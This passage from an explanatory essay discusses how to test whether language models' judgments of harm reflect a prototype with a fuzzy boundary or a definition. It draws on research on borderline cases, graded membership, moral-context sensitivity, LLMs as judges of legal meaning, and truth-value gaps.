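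Other explanations are possible. Some of the new scenarios were bizarre (one was about an "elderly mosquito"), and a model may have treated the odd word as a mistake and judged the scenario it expected. The instructions said that strange wording was not an error, but models don't always follow instructions. The models also saw example scenarios with ratings before they answered, which might have encouraged them to give extreme scores. People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. For freeing rightfully convicted prisoners, the average rating was −1.35, but opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93.

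Insensitivity to wording can make a model appear to follow a rule. For example, a model might give the same verdict on an act whether or not it was intended and whether or not it involved direct contact. It might do so because it applies the rule that harm means leaving someone worse off, or because it barely responds to changes in a story. The test therefore needs changes that should affect the verdict as well as changes that shouldn't, with about the same number of words altered in each. It also helps to ask the model what happened in the story. If it correctly answers that the doll felt nothing but still rates the act as badly as before, misreading alone doesn't explain the rating.

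### Whether newer models notice more

The models in the rewording experiment are old, so newer ones may do better. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested a different kind of small change on 22 models, including some newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from dilemmas in which a person must decide whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

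They then changed the context in one of three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as her family. The possible actions stayed the same. Sauter and Schirmer measured the effect as a difference between two probabilities:

shift = (chance of breaking the rule in the new version) − (chance of breaking it in the original)

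Each probability came from 60 answers, with the form of the question and the order of the options varied so that neither would affect the result. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So these models react to small changes that add a moral reason. This result is weaker evidence about surface similarity than the rewording experiment, because vivid suffering or an explicit benefit also adds words associated with a reason to act. A model could react to those words without working out how they bear on the case.

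The models also reacted differently from people. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness had the largest average effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). Most models reacted most strongly to explicit benefits. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether models and people shifted on the same dilemmas, and reported results for the best-aligned model from each of six providers. The 18 rank correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61, and only three reached the level needed for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas, about 0.45. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift the way people did.

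Newer open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek models, were more sensitive than older ones, but newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive and tended to follow the moral rule whatever the context. Turning on the models' reasoning made little difference. A researcher therefore can't assume that a newer model, or one that reasons first, will treat minimal pairs as people do, and would have to check each model on pairs with a known human answer before using it to study harm.

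An average shift of 10 points could mean that a model became 10 points more willing to break the rule in every dilemma, or that it reversed its decision completely in a tenth of them and did not change in the others. The first pattern would suggest that closeness or suffering adds some weight in every dilemma. The second might come from a rule with an exception, such as "do not kill, except to save your family".

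The dilemmas also ask what to do rather than how to classify an act. Someone might be more willing to kill the gang's leader if the hostages are her own children, yet think that killing him harms him just as much whoever the hostages are. If a model's answer to "was the leader harmed?" also changed with who the hostages were, that would be much better evidence that its concept of harm is not a definition than a change in what it chose to do.

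## What borderline cases and graded membership can reveal

If an act counts as a harm when it is similar enough to a prototype, some acts should fall close to the cutoff, and people should be unsure whether those acts are harms. A definition with exact conditions leaves less room for such *borderline cases*, which are neither clearly in nor clearly out of a category. Researchers can find borderline cases by checking where people disagree with each other and where the same person gives different answers on different days.

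### Is a parachute a vehicle?

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the item belonged. The students did the task twice, about a month apart, and another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The 30 students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items with middling typicality ratings, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

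*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) gives the example of a parachute, whose average typicality as a vehicle was 4.38 out of 10. When students were asked whether it is a vehicle, 52 per cent of the answers were "yes", and 30 per cent of the students changed their answer the second time. Everyone said that a car is a vehicle, nobody said that an apartment is, and no one changed their answer about either. A textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*, gives a lower figure of up to 22 per cent for changes of mind about borderline items, presumably because it is an average over a group of items.

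The 30 per cent is informative because it lies between two extremes. If every student had a settled view about parachutes, nobody would have changed their answer. If every student had in effect tossed a coin each time, with a 52 per cent chance of "yes", about half would have changed (2 × 0.52 × 0.48). In general:

share who change their answer = 2 × [m(1 − m) − V]

where m is the average chance of a "yes" and V is the variance of that chance from person to person. For the parachute, V comes to about 0.10, and the most it could be is 0.25. So roughly 40 per cent of the variation came from lasting differences between students, and 60 per cent from students who wavered. This assumes that they had forgotten their first answers. If they remembered some of them, they would look more settled than they were.

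### A cutoff that moves

The threshold model explains both the disagreement and the wavering by letting the cutoff vary. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, assumes that the cutoffs follow a bell curve, which gives:

P(yes) = Φ((s − θ) ÷ σ)

Here s is the item's similarity to the prototype, θ is the average cutoff, and σ is how widely the cutoffs spread around it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, an item with a similarity of 0.4 gets about 16 per cent "yes" answers, one at 0.5 gets 50 per cent, and one at 0.7 gets 98 per cent. Above 0.7, the share of "yes" answers can hardly rise, but typicality still can. So a robin can be a better example of a bird than a penguin even though nearly everyone accepts both as birds.

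The width of the borderline region depends on σ. If σ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, almost nobody would accept the item at 0.4 and almost everybody would accept one at 0.55. A prototype can therefore look like a definition when its cutoff varies little, so a lack of borderline cases would not rule out that the model's concept of harm is a prototype.

In his 1998 reanalysis of McCloskey and Glucksberg's results, Hampton fitted this curve to 482 items in 17 categories. Typicality predicted 86 per cent of the variance in the share of "yes" answers. Clear cases account for part of that success, because anyone could predict that few people will call a car an animal. Among the 324 items that got between 5 and 95 per cent "yes", the predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.85, so typicality still predicted about 72 per cent of the variance, which is a close fit for a single predictor.

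Thirty-six items were far from the curve predicting membership from typicality. Fewer people classed whales, porpoises and seals as fish than typicality predicted, and more people classed tomatoes and olives as fruit. People seem to have relied more on their knowledge of biology when judging membership, and more on appearance when judging typicality. With artefacts, people were instead less likely to accept an item that fitted better in another category. A refrigerator, for example, is a fairly typical piece of furniture, but many people would rather call it an appliance.

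Hampton accepts that the whale and tomato examples are the best evidence for rules in these data. He proposes instead that people use the same features for both judgements but weight them differently. The psychologist Lance Rips had objected that a theory whose weights can change from task to task can fit almost any result. The objection has some force, although a weighted sum can't reproduce every possible rule.

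Surgery may resemble a harm without being one, as a whale resembles a fish. A researcher could ask a model to rate how typical a few hundred acts are as harms, ask separately whether each is a harm, and plot the membership answers against the typicality ratings. If surgery the patient agreed to fell well below the curve, and an unnoticed bank error that left a customer poorer fell well above it, these outliers would suggest that leaving someone worse off matters more for membership than for typicality. They would be more useful than the curve itself because they show which features affect the two judgements differently.

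### Whether typicality and membership differ in kind

The threshold model derives typicality and membership from the same quantity. The cognitive scientists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that this can't be right. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds. Membership also has an upper limit, while typicality may not, since a bully can always become more hateful and so more typical of bullies. They concluded that the two judgements come from different psychological processes.

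Hampton replies that two measures can depend on the same quantity without having the same range. Everyone would agree that the top two notes on a piano are both high, and that one is higher than the other. Both judgements depend on pitch. A teacher can likewise use the same exam marks to pass or fail students and to rank them.

This reply rebuts the argument that typicality and membership *must* have different sources, but it does not show that they have the same one. Even if they share a source in the case of harm, it could be severity rather than similarity to a prototype.

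Kamp and Partee raised a different, logical problem. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, and in its standard version "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts. Suppose it is half true that reading the flatmate's diary harmed her. Then it is also half true that it did not, and so half true that it both did and did not, which sounds like a plain contradiction.

Kamp and Partee proposed using *supervaluation*, which considers every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. Under each boundary, the diary either is a harm or isn't, so the contradiction is false under all of them and therefore simply false. An item's degree of membership is the share of acceptable boundaries that include it. If the boundary for "tall" could lie anywhere from 170 to 180 centimetres, a man of 172 centimetres is tall to degree 0.2. Men of 185 and 200 centimetres are both tall to degree 1, so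 this method can't explain why one might be a better example than the other. Kamp and Partee concluded that typicality needs a separate account.

Hampton points out that their method only works if something puts the borderline cases in order. Height does this for "tall", but nothing so simple explains why a tomato is more of a fruit than a pumpkin is. He thinks the order has to come from similarity, which typicality also depends on. He also has his own explanation of why contradictions sound false, which is that a person has only one cutoff on any one occasion, and the diary can't be both above and below it.

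People don't always treat a statement like "chess both is and isn't a sport" as a contradiction. They might mean that chess is competitive but involves no exertion. In one of Hampton's studies, 60 per cent of participants counted mushrooms as vegetables and none counted them as fruit, but all of them counted mushrooms as "fruits or vegetables". If people applied a fixed rule for each category and then combined the results, no more than 60 per cent could have counted mushrooms as "fruits or vegetables".

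Researchers could run the same test on a model. If the model called the diary "a harm or an insult" far more often than its separate verdicts on harm and insult allow, it would not be combining two fixed rules. It might instead be treating the phrase as the name of a broader category, as Hampton suspects people do with fruits and vegetables.

### One curve, several explanations

An S-shaped curve of "yes" answers fits the threshold model, but other processes produce exactly the same curve. The table uses the values above (θ = 0.5, σ = 0.1) for items with similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

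| Where the answers come from | Share of "yes" | Share who change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a fixed, sharp cutoff, but the cutoffs differ | 16%, 50%, 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The category has one sharp boundary that nobody knows, and people guess afresh each time | 16%, 50%, 98% | 27%, 50%, 4% |
| Items belong to different degrees, and people say "yes" with a matching probability | 16%, 50%, 98% | 27%, 50%, 4% |

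In the first row, nobody has a graded concept, and the curve appears only because the researcher averaged over people. A retest would reveal this, because each person would give the same answers again. But a retest can't distinguish between the other two rows, which correspond to rival theories of what vagueness is.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vagueness is ignorance. On this view, a man becomes tall at an exact height, and people are unsure only because they don't know what it is. Similarly, a billionaire would be harmed at an exact loss, perhaps 1,204 dollars. Hampton objects that nobody can explain how the word "tall" became attached to one precise height. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently, either one nation is systematically wrong or each has its own boundary. The same question then arises for smaller and smaller groups, until every speaker has a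 private boundary.

One experiment by Nicolao Bonini and colleagues seems to support the ignorance view. The smallest height people called tall was greater than the largest they called not tall, leaving a gap between them. They left the same kind of gap for "above average height", which has an exact boundary. Hampton considers this weak support, because the two judgements differ in many other ways. The experiment does show that people can leave a gap even when an exact boundary exists, so a gap in someone's verdicts about harm would not prove that harm has no exact boundary.

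Hampton thinks a case feels vague because of people's beliefs about language. They sense that others would disagree about the case, or that they might answer differently on another occasion. On this view, there is no correct boundary to be ignorant of, because a word's meaning depends on how the whole community uses it, and everyone else is equally unsure.

In a 2004 study, he also let people answer that an item was clearly in a category, clearly not in it, or intermediate, and asked those who chose "intermediate" to pick a reason. The reasons divided about evenly between not knowing enough, words with more than one meaning, and uncertainty about whether to take the category broadly or narrowly. People cited ignorance mostly for biological categories, such as birds. An "intermediate" answer can therefore mean quite different things.

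A definition can produce the same curve. Suppose everyone defines harm as leaving someone worse off by more than a trivial amount, but people disagree about what is trivial. Then s is the size of the loss, θ is the average cutoff for a trivial loss, and the share of "yes" answers follows the formula even though the concept has a single condition and no prototype.

Hampton says his argument changes little whether similarity means likeness to a summary, likeness to stored cases, or something that includes causes. He also notes that the threshold model gives a necessary and sufficient condition of a kind, since an item belongs if and only if it is similar enough. A smooth curve is therefore evidence of a cutoff on some quantity. To show that the quantity is similarity to a prototype, a researcher would still need to find several features that can make up for one another, as in a weighted sum.

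The ends of the curve are no more decisive than the middle. Φ never quite reaches 0 or 1, which seems to imply that a mountain is furniture to some tiny degree. Hampton prefers a curve that does reach them. If membership is 0 below a similarity of L and 1 above a similarity of H, then up to the midpoint between them:

membership = 2 × [(s − L) ÷ (H − L)]²

and the upper half mirrors the lower. With L at 0.3 and H at 0.7, an item at 0.4 belongs to degree 0.125, compared with 0.16 before. Probabilities from a language model can't settle which curve is right, because such a model normally gives every possible word a probability above zero.

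### Different cutoffs or different criteria

People may disagree about a borderline case because they have different cutoffs or because they have different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call the first kind of disagreement vagueness and the second ambiguity. Two people might both think that a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough. A third might care more about rules and competition, and so count darts but not hiking.

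People can disagree about how strictly to apply a concept or about which criteria matter, and the two kinds of disagreement leave different patterns in their answers. If everyone judges sports by how strenuous they are, anyone who accepts darts as a sport should also accept hiking, however strict or lenient she is. If some people accept only darts and others accept only hiking, no single ranking fits them all. Judgments of harm could also differ in this second way, since people who care most about welfare might rank the unnoticed bank error above the diary, while people who care most about rights might do the reverse.

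Verheyen and Storms used a statistical model that looks for such groups without knowing in advance who belongs to which. Within each group:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

where β is the item's position in that group's order, θ is the person's cutoff and α sets how steep the curve is. The curve has nearly the same shape as Φ. The main difference from the original threshold model is that the answer remains partly a matter of chance even when a person's cutoff stays the same. Verheyen and colleagues had introduced this version partly to explain why people change their minds after a month in which nothing relevant has happened.

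The data came from 250 Belgian students, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories. To decide how many groups there were, Verheyen and Storms used a score that falls as a model fits the answers better and rises as it becomes more complex, so lower is better. For sports, two groups scored best, at 3,290, compared with 3,531 for one group and 3,413 for three. For fruit, one group scored best.

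| Category | Groups | Share of students in each |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% |

Different cutoffs could explain the disagreement in three categories, but explaining it in the other five also required different criteria. The groups still ordered items similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 for sports and 0.73 even for fish. For fish, the larger group thought whales were more likely to be members than oysters, and the smaller group thought the reverse. When the researchers compared the orders with lists of features, they found that the groups in each category shared the most important set of features but weighted others differently.

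The method does not show whether the students in a group share a definition or a prototype. Either would put the items in a consistent order, and Verheyen and Storms assumed that noun categories like these have no necessary and sufficient conditions. The method could also miss small groups, since each additional group adds 24 item positions to the model and the score penalises each position.

A researcher could apply the same method to a language model's judgments of harm in separate conversations, to see whether the conversations fall into groups with different rankings of the acts.

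### A dog in a hot car

Suppose a man leaves his dog in a hot car with the windows slightly open, and the dog seems well when he comes back. A court must decide whether he harmed the dog, and the judge wonders what people would ordinarily say. A researcher asks a language model the same question and gets "yes" in 40 per cent of the samples. Several things could explain that figure, and each leads to different predictions.

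| Possible reason | What the researcher can do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Take many more | The figure may move well away from 40% |
| An unclear question | State the missing facts and specify the sense of "harm" | The figure moves towards 0% or 100% |
| A mix of speakers | Get verdicts on many cases in each conversation | Conversations fall into distinct groups |
| A graded concept | All of the above | The figure stays near 40% |

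The first is the easiest to check. With 20 samples, a result of 40 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. With 200 samples, the range narrows to about 33 to 47 per cent.

Repeating the same question reveals much less about a model than about a person. When a student changed her mind about the parachute, that revealed something about her that couldn't be seen in the average. If a model answers in one word and each sample starts afresh, every answer is an independent draw from the same probabilities. With a 40 per cent chance of "yes", two answers will differ 48 per cent of the time, whatever the reason for the 40 per cent. A retest is useful only when something else changes, such as the wording. The table shows two invented models with the same average over ten paraphrases of the question about the dog.

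| | Every wording gets 40% "yes" | Four wordings always get "yes" and six never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of "yes" | 40% | 40% |
| Two answers to the same wording differ | 48% | 0% |
| Two answers to different wordings differ | 48% | 53% |

The second model answers each individual question with certainty. If the four wordings that get a "yes" all use "harmful" to describe leaving the dog, and the other six use "was harmed" to describe the dog, the model may be distinguishing a dangerous act from an actual injury. That distinction would be sensible, and it would mean that the researcher's paraphrases differed in meaning. If the wordings differ only in whether "yes" comes before "no", the variation has nothing to do with harm.

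It would also help to state how hot it was, how long the man was away and whether a vet found anything wrong, though more detail may not remove the disagreement. Hampton describes an experiment in which people judged borderline cases with or without an elaborate scenario. The scenario did not reduce how much they disagreed with each other or how often they changed their minds. If a model is still uncertain after the researcher has supplied every relevant fact, the uncertainty is more likely to be about what "harm" means than about what happened to the dog.

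### Models as judges of ordinary meaning

Judges have asked language models questions like this. In a case about whether insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom asked models what the word ordinarily means. He argued that they might be good at this because they learn how ordinary people use words from text ranging from novels to comment threads.

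In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a car policy covers accessories, and the question is whether a satellite navigation system is an accessory. They asked 14 open models and GPT-4 about each dispute, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. A model with a stable view should reach the same conclusion every time, changing its literal answer only where the wording requires it.

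Slight changes in the format of the question could lead the models to very different conclusions, and the results also varied with the family and size of the model. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with 1,338 American speakers of English who had judged the same disputes. The correlations were at most moderate, and reached that level only for some models on some forms of the question. The models' probabilities were no more reliable than their written answers. The researchers worry that someone with a stake in a case could pick the wording that gives the answer they want.

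They also question Newsom's reasoning. A model asked what a word means may draw on what people say about language, in dictionaries and online discussions, instead of on how people use the word. For harm, this is the familiar difference between how a model defines harm and what it judges harmful.

The threshold model predicts some sensitivity to wording for borderline cases, so such sensitivity is not always a sign of failure. Suppose a change of wording lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.45. The share of "yes" rises from 50 to 69 per cent for an item at 0.5, but only from 98 to 99 per cent for an item at 0.7. Insurance disputes that depend on the meaning of a word are likely to include many borderline cases. A researcher who studies harm should therefore test the same paraphrases on clear cases, such as a punch and a birthday present. If the paraphrases change those verdicts too, the language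 model handles the form of the question poorly. If they change only the verdict on the dog, the dog may simply be a borderline case.

The people in the insurance study could also answer "can't decide", while the models had to choose between "yes" and "no". A forced choice hides the difference between someone who thinks a case is open and someone who has a weak opinion about it.

### Giving a model a third answer

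Letting the model answer "neither" is a remedy only if the model can use that answer where it fits. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, found that several models rarely do. They tested the models on plural sentences, for which linguists have a fairly clear account of when "neither" is right.

In one of the 100 scenarios, a card has five hearts, three of them red. "The hearts were red" isn't true, because two weren't, and "The hearts weren't red" isn't true either, because three were. Adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false, which linguists call a *truth-value gap*. Adding "all" removes the gap, since "All the hearts were red" is simply false.

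The researchers gave the sentences to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and let them answer "true", "false" or "neither". The models had almost no trouble with sentences that contained "all", or with cards on which every heart was red. But on average they answered "neither" to both members of a pair in only 5 per cent of scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15 per cent.

| Sentence about the mixed group | Answered "neither" |
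|---|---|
| The hearts were red | 40% |
| The hearts weren't red | 8% |
| Both sentences in the same scenario | 5% |

The models marked the negative sentence as false 84 per cent of the time. Nakshbandi and colleagues think that a model tends to read "the hearts were red" as "all the hearts were red" and "the hearts weren't red" as "none of the hearts were red", and marks both as false. So the models seem to identify correctly when each sentence would be true, but they treat "not true" as "false".

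Explaining the rule to the models had mixed results. Yi-1.5 recognised the gap in 56 per cent of scenarios, up from 1 per cent, but Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99 per cent, up from 54 per cent. These results call for caution because the basic prompt told each model to act as a "strict logician", which may have encouraged it to choose between true and false. The models are also small, and larger ones might do better.

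A plural sentence such as "the hearts are red" can be hard to judge even when each heart is clearly red or clearly not. Researchers studying harm could easily mistake this difficulty for a borderline case of harm. If a leak makes three of a street's five residents ill, a model might label "the leak harmed the residents" false because two of them were unaffected. That answer would not be evidence about its concept of harm. Cases with a single victim avoid this problem.

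More generally, a model may treat an open question as settled. People might disagree about the dog for good reasons, and some might think the question has no definite answer. If the model picks the same side every time, the judge sees a confident "yes" and no sign of the disagreement. As with the models that judged the company chairman, such uniform answers need not come from a sharp boundary.

The opposite mistake is to take a mix of speakers for a graded concept. Checking whether the conversations fall into groups guards against this, unless the answers within a conversation agree only because the model keeps later answers consistent with earlier ones. To test for that, the researcher could insert a first answer that the model did not choose, such as "no" for the dog, and see whether the later answers change to fit it.

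When the model chooses "neither", the researcher should also ask why, as Hampton did with people. The model could answer that facts are missing, that "harm" has more than one sense, or that the case lies on the boundary even when the facts and the sense are clear. Only the last answer would be evidence of a borderline case. The researcher should also include some questions to which most people would answer "neither", such as whether a man slightly above average height is tall. If the model answers "yes" or "no" to those too, we can't infer anything about its concept of harm from the fact that it never chose "neither" for the dog.
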